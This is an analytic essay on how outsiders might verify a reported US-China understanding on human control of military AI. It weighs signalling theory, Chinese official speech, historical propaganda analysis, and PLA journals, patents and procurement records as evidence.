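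Their model fits a promise about drones fairly well. Suppose the share of strikes that PLA officers would review in a war is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Beijing knows the share. Washington wants to act on the true figure, but Beijing would like it to act on one 0.1 higher. An exact report would not be credible, since Beijing would always add a little and Washington would always discount it. But Beijing can credibly say "low" for shares below 0.3 and "high" for shares above it. Washington then assumes the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the truth is 0.2, Beijing would like Washington to believe 0.3, so it says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

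In the model, messages become less precise as the two sides' interests diverge. Once Beijing wants Washington to believe a figure at least 0.25 above the truth, its messages carry no information. A government that wants foreigners to think it fully restrained, whatever it is doing, is well past that point. The model therefore gives a reason to listen to a rival that would lose something if Washington overestimated its restraint. Two governments that both fear an accidental war have some interest in being understood accurately, so talks between their officers about how to interpret the behavior of each other's drones might be informative even when speeches about responsible AI are not.

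### Costly signals and audiences

A costly signal is an act that would set back a state with hostile intentions more than a state without them. For example, an army could fit its drones with a lock that stops them firing until an operator sends a code. An army that planned to let its drones attack on their own would give up that ability, while an army with no such plan would lose little. But if the lock is software, an engineer may be able to remove it in an afternoon, in which case an army that planned such attacks would also lose little by installing it.

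In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by taking an expensive step now, such as moving troops to a border, or tie his hands by arranging to face a penalty later if he goes back on his word. Fearon had argued in a 1994 article that public threats tie a leader's hands because voters or colleagues punish him for backing down. He called this punishment audience costs and thought that democracies could probably generate more of them, which would make their threats more believable.

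Jessica Weeks found in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that most kinds of autocracy signalled about as credibly as democracies. In many autocracies, a party elite can remove the leader even if voters cannot, and foreigners can see that it has this power. The exceptions to her finding included personal dictatorships, where the leader controls the people who might otherwise punish him. If she is right, Xi's promises have probably become less binding, because he abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has filled the top of the party with his own supporters.

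Jessica Chen Weiss identified street protesters as a different audience. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese authorities let students protest. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan, they prevented protests. Weiss argued in 2013 that nationalist protests are dangerous to the government because they can turn against it and are hard to stop. Allowing one is therefore a credible signal of resolve, and stopping one suggests a willingness to compromise. Her argument fits the evidence that censors worry more about people gathering than about criticism.

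Later survey experiments by Weiss and Allan Dafoe found mixed evidence of audience costs in China. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, which looks like an audience cost. But they approved of vague threats even when nothing followed, so a Chinese leader can apparently gain public approval by making vague threats without acting on them. Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much in democracies either. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied American crises and concluded in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves to act.

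Almost all of this work concerns threats, but the Shenzhen understanding is a promise of restraint. It would bind Xi only if an audience at home would find out that he had broken it and would mind. The rules on military information make it unlikely that they would find out. It is also doubtful that they would mind, because few Chinese officers would turn on a leader for letting software help them win. Americans would be more likely to find out if their own government broke it, but they might not mind either if the operation had gone well.

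### Orders that officials have to hear

The strongest reason to read controlled speech is that leaders use it to instruct their own officials. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and the PLA has about two million people in uniform, too many for their leaders to brief in private. Party documents coordinate the party and the state, as Joel Wuthnow noted in The Asan Forum, and each bureaucracy turns the general guidance into plans of its own. If Xi misled his officials about what he wanted, they would do the wrong things, a risk he doesn't run by misleading Washington.

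How much a verifier can learn from official speech therefore depends partly on how many people must act on a decision. An article in War on the Rocks applies similar reasoning to Taiwan. It finds a conspicuous lack of evidence that Beijing has decided to take the island by force, and argues that the best evidence of such a decision would be signs that unification had moved ahead of other policy goals. Ministries, provinces and state companies would all need to hear about a change that large, so its absence from the record is some evidence that it hasn't happened. A few hundred engineers could build a drone that picks its own targets, and their director could brief them in private, so official silence about such a project is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

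Instructions can also be vague on purpose. In the early 1990s Deng Xiaoping told party officials to hide their capabilities and bide their time in foreign policy, but also to "do something". Wuthnow thinks the contradiction left later leaders as much room as possible, and he infers little about intentions from it. Other phrases are meant to honour a person. On this reading, the party put Xi Jinping Thought into its constitution mainly to show how powerful he was.

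Analysts can learn more from changes in a fixed phrase. From 2002, party leaders said China was in a "period of strategic opportunity", meaning that the world was calm enough for it to concentrate on development. Wuthnow, writing around 2019, suggested watching whether they dropped the phrase as its original 20 years ran out. In his 2022 report to the party congress, Xi said instead that opportunities existed alongside risks and challenges. Several million officials learned from the new wording that the leadership now expected more trouble abroad, and foreigners could read it on the same day, although it didn't reveal any plan.

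PLA commanders use the military textbook *Science of Military Strategy* as a reference, according to Morris, who treats such texts as guides to Chinese behaviour but does not expect them to predict it.

### Whose words count

Specialists rank Chinese sources by how strongly they commit the leadership. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), written for the US National Defense University, bases the authority of a leader's statement on his office. A provincial party chief ranks below a member of the Politburo, who ranks below a member of its Standing Committee, the handful of people at the top of the party. The paper also classes formal government protests and party congress reports as authoritative.

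Wuthnow credits the scholar Michael Swaine with identifying a quasi-authoritative level beneath this one, which includes commentaries published under punning pen names in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. "Zhong Sheng", for example, sounds like a person's name but also suggests "the voice of China". Readers in the system know that an institution is speaking, but the leadership can disown the article more easily than a speech. Academics and think-tank experts rank below that, and personal opinions are at the bottom. Wuthnow writes that an alarming remark by a senior officer in a television debate does not mean escalation is imminent, though it may show which ideas people are discussing in public.

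Low-ranking sources are most useful when the leadership has not made up its mind. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese policy circles debated how threatening the United States was, and the debate ended in an official judgment. Someone who read only party documents would have seen that judgment without learning which other views had been considered.

A speaker's rank establishes whose view a statement expresses, but not whether to believe it. Xi is China's most senior speaker, and the official news agency published his remark about human control, so it is certainly party policy to say this. But the remark doesn't bind anyone to act on it. An obscure order from the Central Military Commission telling brigades who must approve a drone strike would be much better evidence, because officers would have to follow it. In the United States, Bessent's remarks to CNBC rank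 below a signed presidential statement, and no such statement has appeared.

### Warnings before the use of force

Godwin and Miller studied China's official statements before it fought in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962, in the Soviet border clashes of 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. The statements followed a similar course each time. Protests came first from lower levels and then from higher ones, and if the dispute went on, implied threats of force gave way to explicit ones. The statements were meant to deter the opponent and, if that failed, to justify China's decision to fight. A typical late warning was that nobody should mistake Chinese restraint for weakness. US threats also vary in strength, and "no option has been taken off the table" is noticeably weaker than "the military option is on the table".

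War did not always follow the warnings. Beijing issued them over the American campaign in Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, and over Taiwan in 1991, but did not use force in either case. Godwin and Miller found similar signalling in three later disputes over Taiwan, none of which led to an attack on the island. A warning therefore raised the probability of war only moderately. Silence was better evidence, because warnings had preceded all four major conflicts, so a major attack without one was unlikely.

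This silence was informative because Beijing made threats to deter its opponent, so it needed the opponent to hear them. Even so, the warnings seldom revealed the details of the operation. Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River into Korea at night and surprised the Americans. In 1979 Vietnam knew that an attack was coming but not where or when. China came closest to attacking without warning in January 1974, when it seized some of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam. South Vietnam had lost its American protection and a quick success was likely, but China had still made a threat earlier that month. Godwin and Miller concluded that Beijing would skip the warnings only where it could win quickly and leave the enemy unable to respond, which they thought implausible against the United States.

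Four conflicts are a small sample, and all of them took place under Mao or Deng. Godwin and Miller acknowledge that Chinese decisions now involve many more institutions and that outsiders don't know how much influence the PLA has in a crisis. The bigger difficulty for military AI is that a government that decides to let machines launch attacks doesn't need to warn anyone in order to benefit, and may benefit more if nobody knows. The PLA's silence on the matter is therefore not useful evidence in the way that silence was in 1962.

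### Nazi propaganda and the captured files

Intelligence services have seldom been able to check their reading of propaganda against what the other government was really thinking, but the United States had a chance to do so after the Second World War. Its Federal Communications Commission had run a service that monitored enemy broadcasts, the forerunner of the CIA's translation service. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* recounts that the service's first analytic report appeared on 6 December 1941. It noted that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no peace appeals. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The absence of appeals was evidence because analysts knew that Tokyo had broadcast them before, but it could not have shown where Japan would attack.

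Alexander George of RAND, an American research organisation, examined the service's work on Germany. George (1955), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, addressed the hardest part of that work, predicting what an opponent would do next. For his 1959 book *Propaganda Analysis*, he reconstructed the reasoning in 20 cases and compared the conclusions with captured German documents. He could score only the inferences for which those documents provided evidence, so his accuracy rate does not cover the others.

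According to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a CIA review of George's book, British analysts did better than the Americans on the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany later fired at London. In 1943 German propaganda was promising revenge for Allied bombing. The British assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead his own public about something so important to it, because the disappointment would hurt him. They concluded that some new weapon probably existed. They also reasoned that he wouldn't raise hopes more than about three months before he could satisfy them, and used this to estimate when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready.

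The British inference worked even though Goebbels lied constantly, because it rested on how much a particular lie would have harmed him. But the British were estimating what Berlin expected in 1943, and even a correct estimate would not have told them when the attacks would begin. The first flying bombs reached London only in June 1944, after Allied bombers had attacked the launch sites.

The FCC's American analysts did badly on the Allied invasion of North Africa in November 1942. Nobody had told them about the plan or asked them to look for signs that Germany was worried about the region, so they kept searching German broadcasts for attitudes to a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. British analysts had been better briefed. An analyst today who reads Chinese journals for evidence of fully autonomous weapons could similarly miss articles about officers who approve a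 machine's choices without looking at them.

George also recognised that a government may forgo propaganda before an operation to preserve surprise. Analysts would then fail to predict the operation, but might still judge its aims once it had begun. He cautiously concluded that the technique could diagnose certain things fairly objectively and that analysts could improve it. Much of its value came from noticing small changes of wording, whether a word appeared at all, and differences in what a government told different audiences. Modern analysts can compare *PLA Daily* with Chinese diplomats' speeches in the same way, but they can't yet check the results against Beijing's files.

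### A hundred articles on military AI

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, is the best recent attempt to read the PLA's own writing on AI. It reviews more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and news media, dated January 2024 to July 2025, and statements by senior officers. PLA institutions publish some of the journals, and others belong to the defence industry or to civilian computer science but often carry work by PLA researchers.

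Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues found work on recognising targets, tracking ships, predicting what an enemy drone will do, dividing targets among a swarm and keeping data links open despite jamming. Studies of weapons far outnumbered studies of logistics. *PLA Daily* carried one or two articles a month on AI and the kill chain.

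One of these, a January 2025 article in the PLA's flagship newspaper, bears directly on the Shenzhen understanding. Written by two people from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, it describes a system that would work like a taxi dispatcher. Commanders would issue a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The newspaper published the article, so its editors considered the idea respectable, but it is still the opinion of two people in a brigade. The article doesn't show that anyone has ordered such a system, and it leaves unclear whether an officer could still stop a strike.

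Other writers gave humans a larger role. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that AI models can't take responsibility for actions, so users must understand the models' limits and establish who is accountable. Several authors worried about software that invents facts, or about "information cocoons" in which a commander sees only what the machine selects. Most of these writers seem concerned that bad advice would lose battles. That is a practical reason to keep officers in charge, and it could weaken as the software improves.

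Together, the articles are good evidence of what PLA researchers are working on. A journal paper on dividing targets among drones takes months of skilled work, which makes it harder to fake than a slogan. The articles are much weaker evidence of decisions. Wang and colleagues found detailed reports of units using AI in warehouses, but only concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperating drones, with no sign of use in the field. However, they cite a January 2026 state television programme in which researchers at a PLA university tested swarms using real aircraft and one operator could control more than 200 drones. A human was "involved" in that test, to use Bessent's word, but one person can't have considered 200 actions separately.

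The contrast between warehouses and weapons is hard to interpret. The PLA may have automated its warehouses first because that is easier, or Chinese media may describe warehouses because censors allow it. Finding no fielded weapon is therefore close to the 90% case in the worked example and should change an analyst's estimate very little.

A hundred articles in PLA journals provide less evidence than a hundred independent sources would, because their writers share censors, employers and a fashion for intelligentization, which Xi has made a priority. Wang and colleagues consider their sample representative partly because its research directions match the PLA's stated goals. But writers who want promotion would choose topics that fit those goals whether or not the PLA was acting on them. The researchers could read only the abstracts of many articles, and the articles were too recent for citations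 to show which ones mattered. The researchers also leave open how often the PLA puts ideas from its journals into practice.

### What the journals leave out

Wang and colleagues found little PLA writing on whether military AI could cause a war to escalate, escape human control or help spread weapons of mass destruction, all of which Western specialists discuss at length. The researchers offer three explanations for this silence without choosing between them. PLA writers may lack interest or fail to see the danger, they may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or they may regard it as a job for civilian experts, some of whom do write about it.

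These journals' silence on escalation is weak evidence of indifference, because the same sample also lacks articles on a subject the PLA cares about deeply. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI politically reliable, even though the party's control of the army is the PLA's first principle. They suggest that PLA writers may take reliable AI for granted.

The silence is also incomplete. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In February 2025 an official PLA social media account criticised Google for loosening its limits on military AI, and the PLA cautioned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". These statements present the danger as coming from the United States, and criticising a rival carries no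 risk for PLA writers. The statements show that these writers understand the argument about escalation, but not that they apply it to their own weapons.

All the journal articles predate Shenzhen, which makes them a useful baseline. If Xi meant what Bessent says he agreed to, PLA officers will eventually need to know which operations count as major and who must approve them. New articles on human approval in *PLA Daily*, or lessons on it in officers' textbooks, would be modest evidence that an order had gone out. If none appear, that would be only slight evidence against an order, because the Central Military Commission can also send orders that foreigners will not see.

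## Reading civilian research, patents and purchase notices

The Central Military Commission can keep an order secret more easily than it can hide the work of everyone who supplies the army. A drone that chooses its own targets needs software to recognise vehicles, navigate without a satellite signal and divide tasks with other drones. Civilian engineers develop much of that software, and they publish papers, file patents and bid for contracts to advance their careers or make money. They are less likely than a speechwriter to mislead foreigners on purpose. But they describe the technology and rarely reveal who will use it or under what orders.

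### Papers

Suppose a team at a civilian university publishes a method for dividing a search area among 50 drones. The paper will list the authors, their employers and usually the funders. It will describe the method and compare it with older ones, often only in simulation. It won't identify the final user, because there usually isn't one yet. The method is dual use, since it works equally well for finding wildfires and tanks. Years later, a company might turn it into a product and sell it to the PLA without the authors' knowledge.

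Language models are even harder to trace, because an army can download a finished model and train it further on its own documents without telling the people who built it. Chinese military researchers did this with Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a program that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built from a fairly small version of Llama. They designed it for military dialogue and for analysing open sources. Meta's licence forbade military use, and nobody reading Meta's research could have known that the PLA would become a user.

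The Chinese researchers reported that ChatBIT beat a similar model, Vicuna-13B, on standard scores for translation and summarising. In one example, they asked both models about the US Army Research Laboratory, and only ChatBIT answered correctly. They thought ChatBIT was ready to answer soldiers' questions and support operations. But the scores measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, so a model trained on military text should do well on military questions. The tests don't show that any unit has used ChatBIT.

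Cheung also thinks the research suggests that Beijing does not want to reduce the risks of military AI, even though a retired Chinese general, He Lei, called on the United Nations in September 2024 to restrict AI in warfare. That doesn't follow, because an army can want better software and also want limits on what everyone's software may do. A program that answers questions about an American laboratory is also hardly evidence about autonomous weapons. Cheung's account of an experiment at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, is more relevant. In entirely simulated combat, researchers there had Llama 2 set the strategy for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the rapid adjustments, and the combination scored 25 to 31% better.

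Papers are also an incomplete record, because scientists seldom publish failures, companies keep their best methods to themselves, and reviewers hold back secret work. A paper becomes much better evidence when another source, such as a later PLA contract with the same laboratory on the same subject, identifies a customer.

### Patents

A patent application names the people or organisation claiming an invention and describes how the invention is supposed to work. It usually contains more technical detail than a press release, but the applicant may not have built the invention, and the owner may not be the eventual user.

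Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchase records for an investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025. Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, had filed a patent on using a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. The swarm's targets were "low, slow, small", which is military shorthand for drones and light aircraft, so the patent alone does not show that China means to let language models decide whom to kill. Many governments that would object to a machine attacking soldiers might accept one that shot down other drones.

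Incidental details in a patent can reveal more than the invention. Reuters found 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States barred from export to China in September 2022. The applicants worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at the "Seven Sons", a group of universities that do research for the military. They had little reason to make this detail up. But Reuters could not tell whether the chips had reached China before the ban, and one set of chips could have been used for many of the inventions.

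Patent counts are poor evidence of intention. Chinese universities and local governments have often rewarded people for filing patents, so a rise in applications may reflect the rewards. The counts also leave out secret patents and the most recent applications, which the patent office may take up to 18 months to publish.

### What the PLA asks for

Purchase notices have an advantage over papers and patents because the PLA, as the buyer, writes them. It also has a practical reason to be accurate, since a company given a false description will build the wrong system. But a notice may come from any stage of a long process. The PLA publishes a request, companies bid, and one wins a contract. The winner then has to deliver a working system, a unit has to test it, and commanders have to decide whether to use it. The public record covers the early stages fairly well but contains almost nothing about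 the later ones.

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, the Washington research group, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the requests with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then examined a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

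The PLA wanted software to find submarines, track satellites, combine pictures from different sensors and predict political events from news and social media. It asked for programs to make deepfakes and others to detect them. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was mainly experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

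For the Shenzhen understanding, the most interesting finding is that the PLA openly asked for help with seeing targets much more often than for help with deciding to attack them. American doctrine divides the process of attacking a target into six steps: finding the target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment.

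One would expect this pattern if the PLA meant to leave attack decisions to its officers, but also if it gave the more sensitive work to its established weapons makers under secret contracts. Probasco and colleagues also set aside for a later study most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where software that decides to attack would be most likely to appear. The pattern is therefore only slight evidence of restraint.

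Translation adds another uncertainty. The Chinese word *mubiao* (目标) can mean something to be shot at or an object in a picture. In the notices about space, the researchers could not always tell whether the PLA wanted to aim at satellites or watch them, or whether an "algorithm" involved AI or only the calculation of orbits. They included the doubtful cases, so their collection probably contains some notices unrelated to AI. It also omits every classified notice.

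Readers also cannot easily check the translations. The notices are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because the material is sensitive, though they invite questions. In 2021, CSET posted the raw contract data for a similar study online. Such work has become harder to test since Chinese officials restricted foreign access to the records.

The PLA publishes such revealing requests probably because it needs to reach companies that have never worked for it. This is a reason to take the requests seriously. The PLA could plant a few false ones to worry the Americans, but planting thousands would waste the time of the suppliers it is trying to attract.

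### DeepSeek in the notices

Analysts can also search the notices for a particular product. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters saw the study before publication but could not verify all the tenders it relied on.

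Cheung and Lau say that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, which would make the DeepSeek documents a tiny share of the total. At that rate, it would post more in three days than CSET collected for eight months of 2020, so the two figures probably measure different things. A verifier should be wary of any percentage calculated from them.

Several of the purchase requests are vivid enough that a reader could mistake them for evidence of existing weapons. In November 2024 the PLA sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them, according to the Jerusalem Post. State media had published pictures of armed robot dogs in earlier Chinese drills. Those pictures are evidence that the PLA had tried out an armed robot, but not that it had received robots that scout in packs.

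Chinese military researchers have explained why a request for DeepSeek might not lead to its use. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at a PLA artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments. Other evaluators complained of delays and results they could not reproduce when the network was under strain. Like the worries in PLA journals about software that invents facts, these complaints give the PLA a practical reason to keep officers in charge.

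### What the PLA buys

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the best-known study of Chinese military AI purchases, is now mainly of historical interest. It draws on 66,207 procurement records published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were classified as confidential or secret, so the researchers knew little about those purchases beyond their existence. The public records included 18,354 contracts for equipment of every kind. The researchers searched for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 contracts, and discarded 180 that had nothing to do with AI, such as education contracts that matched the Chinese word for "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of public PLA contracts from April to November 2020, according to CSET's summary of the study.

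CSET also estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The researchers began with China's official defence budget of $209 billion. They assumed that equipment took about 41% of it, as in 2017, the last year for which China had published details, and that AI took the same share of equipment spending as it did of public contracts:

$209 billion × 41% × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

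CSET calls the result a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and much of the spending on a new technology goes to research. But the calculation applies AI's share of the number of contracts, 1.9%, to a sum of money. The 205 AI contracts with published prices add up to about $49 million, an average of only about $240,000 each. If the PLA's other equipment contracts were larger on average, AI's share of the money was smaller than 1.9%, and the true total could have been below the floor. CSET's larger figure may well be right, but it assumes that AI contracts are about as large on average as the others, which nobody has been able to check.

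The percentage also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned arms companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded most of the 18,354 contracts. About one in 20 of the contracts awarded by the PLA's service branches seemed to involve AI, though neither this figure nor the overall percentage describes the PLA in 2026.

The more recent study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with available prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, so the visible contracts were still small. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

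These 2,857 awards and the 9,000 requests from the same two years do not show that the PLA bought a third of what it wanted. One project can produce several notices before anyone wins it. The researchers were also missing a set of awards from the first four months of 2023, and some awards may never become public.

Even a contract with a known winner and price can be hard to interpret. In October 2020 the PLA's ground force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets". Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell from the contract how the targets would work. The ground force may have wanted drones for its air-defence crews to shoot at, in which case it was preparing to defend against swarms rather than attack with them.

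Outsiders usually need to see a system in use before they can say that the PLA has fielded it. The PLA's Rocket Force has flown the TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone from the private company Sichuan Tengden, on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights show that the PLA bought the drone, received it and uses it, but not whether its software could select a target or what its crews may let it do.

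American records can mislead in the same way. In 2025 the Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of the year, partly to offset China's greater numbers. A Chinese analyst could have mistaken that goal for the number of drones already in service.

### What companies claim

Companies have more reason to exaggerate than most engineers do. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented the P60, a vehicle that could supposedly carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The company said DeepSeek powered it, and Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of Chinese progress. A language model might steer the vehicle, or it might only turn a soldier's spoken instructions into commands. Unless an announcement specifies the model's role, it is of little use to someone checking how much control humans have.

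Universities also advertise their work. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd because the human team would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds. That is too fast for what staff officers normally mean by assessing a scenario, so the system was probably doing something simpler too.

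Some companies, however, have an incentive to keep quiet about their military sales. The United States restricts exports to firms it considers suppliers of the Chinese military, but in 2021 only 8% of the 273 AI suppliers that CSET had identified were on its control or sanctions lists. The rest could lose access to American parts if they publicized their PLA customers. Company websites may therefore exaggerate what a product can do and play down its military buyers.

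### Military-civil fusion

Under China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, civilian companies and universities serve military needs, and the defence industry shares its technology with civilians. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi has made it a central part of his defence policy. If it works as intended, the fact that a paper came from a civilian laboratory is little help to outsiders trying to work out who will use the research.

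The contracts offer some evidence that the old arms industry was still dominant, though many small newcomers also won work. McFaul and colleagues identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies won more money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were either state-owned or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

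Civilian universities also won work with clear military uses. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in a leading Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links, won a contract for prototype hardware to help swarms navigate together. East China Normal University, which the database rated low risk, won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A reader who found a navigation paper from either university and checked only the database would have had little reason to suspect a military customer.

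Ownership can be as hard to trace as use. iFlytek Digital won 20 of the contracts, including one for a decision-support system. That was more than any other company without declared state ownership. It was a subsidiary of the Hefei AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. Anyone who searched the contracts only for the former parent company could have concluded that it had left the business.

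McFaul and colleagues relied on what organisations reported about themselves, so a firm that hid a state owner would count as private. They also could not say whether the fusion policy had caused the pattern, because China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway. Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion would probably never become as seamless as the party hoped, but that it was still critical to China's rise as a military power.

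Even if the boundary between civilian and military research is this porous, treating every Chinese paper on drones as military would make the papers useless as evidence. The analyst would reach the same conclusion whatever the papers contained, and could not notice when a laboratory had begun to work for the PLA. It is better to start with known contracts and trace them to the people and methods involved. This approach will miss secret customers, but the links it finds will be real. A Chinese analyst could use the same method to study American universities, many of which have long done research for the Pentagon.

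### Is China racing to general AI?

The same records have led to a dispute about a much larger ambition, building *general AI* (often called AGI) that could match or surpass people at nearly all mental work. If China's leaders expected to have such a system within a few years, they would have reason to hurry and to hide their progress.

In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas and colleagues at CSET assessed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that the research supported China's public claim to be working towards general AI. As with the PLA's journals, the papers are better evidence of what researchers are working on than of what the government has decided. China has so many researchers that they will produce papers on almost every approach to AI, including many its leaders don't know about.

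ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, presented the opposing case in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer pointed out that the party's Politburo had called for developing general AI in spring 2023. The sceptic replied that the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean "general-purpose AI", a program that does several jobs. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in *People's Daily* explained the term in this more modest sense. The modest reading was fair, since officials take their instructions partly from such articles.

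The believer and the sceptic also disagreed about what China's AI spending showed. The Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials. The believer thought this proved commitment. But when the industry ministry funded general AI projects, it envisaged data centres with just 1,024 specialised chips, and it listed general AI alongside the metaverse. China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate, but had spread them over many small sites. The sceptic thought a government in a race would have concentrated them.

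The believer's best evidence came from company founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had said, "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Alibaba had called it the company's ultimate goal. But these statements concern the companies' aims, and ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Much of the disagreement disappears if the companies' intentions are considered separately from the government's, since Liang may be racing to build AGI while Xi wants better factories.

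China's lack of a central project is weaker evidence against a race to general AI than the sceptic suggests. In the United States, mainly private companies are building towards general AI, and few people conclude that the country isn't trying. Beijing could also encourage its companies without taking over their work, so the lack of a national project counts only against a race organised like the wartime American bomb programme.

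Both sides also rely on a record that would look much the same if Beijing had a secret project. *People's Daily* would still write about factories and hospitals, ministries would still fund ordinary data centres, and civilian scientists would still publish papers on machine reasoning. Such a project might not need many people at first. The record is therefore good evidence of what China's government has openly organised, but poor evidence of what it may have decided in private. A very large project would be harder to hide because it would need enormous numbers of chips, but papers and speeches are a poor way to look for chips.

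ChinaTalk suggested that a new tone in official statements, together with a radical concentration of resources, could mean that Beijing had changed course. By late 2026 the tone had not obviously changed, and in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi had still not adopted Trump's term "super intelligence". In February 2026 Probasco and colleagues still described China as behind the United States in the most advanced models but busy adopting AI for military use. Both observations are slight evidence that China is not racing, although a government hiding a race would choose its words just as carefully. The spending comparisons in the debate are nearly two years old, which is too old to describe China's current effort.

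Even if the sceptic is right that Beijing prefers practical applications to general AI, that would be little comfort to someone checking a promise about human control of weapons. A drone does not need general AI to attack a lorry without permission, and those practical applications include the ones that matter most in war.

### When papers stop appearing

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause, and an American journal printed their short report. In 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force near Voronezh, Flyorov visited the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and no new work on fission from the best-known American specialists. In April he wrote to Stalin that he suspected a secret project.

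He was right about the secrecy. In 1940 American physicists had set up a committee to hold back papers on fission that might help Germany. But his letter was not the first warning to reach Moscow, because in 1941 Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a possible bomb. He also could not have worked out from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. They did not achieve a controlled chain reaction until December 1942.

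Flyorov had an earlier rate to compare with, because physicists had published roughly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery. He also knew who the leading authors were. The departure of many American physicists from their own research to work on radar would have reduced publication across physics, but it would not have removed one of the most active subjects so completely.

A verifier could apply the same conditions to Chinese military AI. Suppose a group in Hefei has been publishing six papers a year on how drones choose targets. If papers appear at random at that average rate, the chance of a year without one is about 0.25%. For a group that averages one paper a year, the chance is about 37%, so a year without papers means almost nothing. Even the first result needs care if the analyst is watching many groups, because among 1,000 groups that each average six papers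 a year, two or three would publish nothing in any given year by chance.

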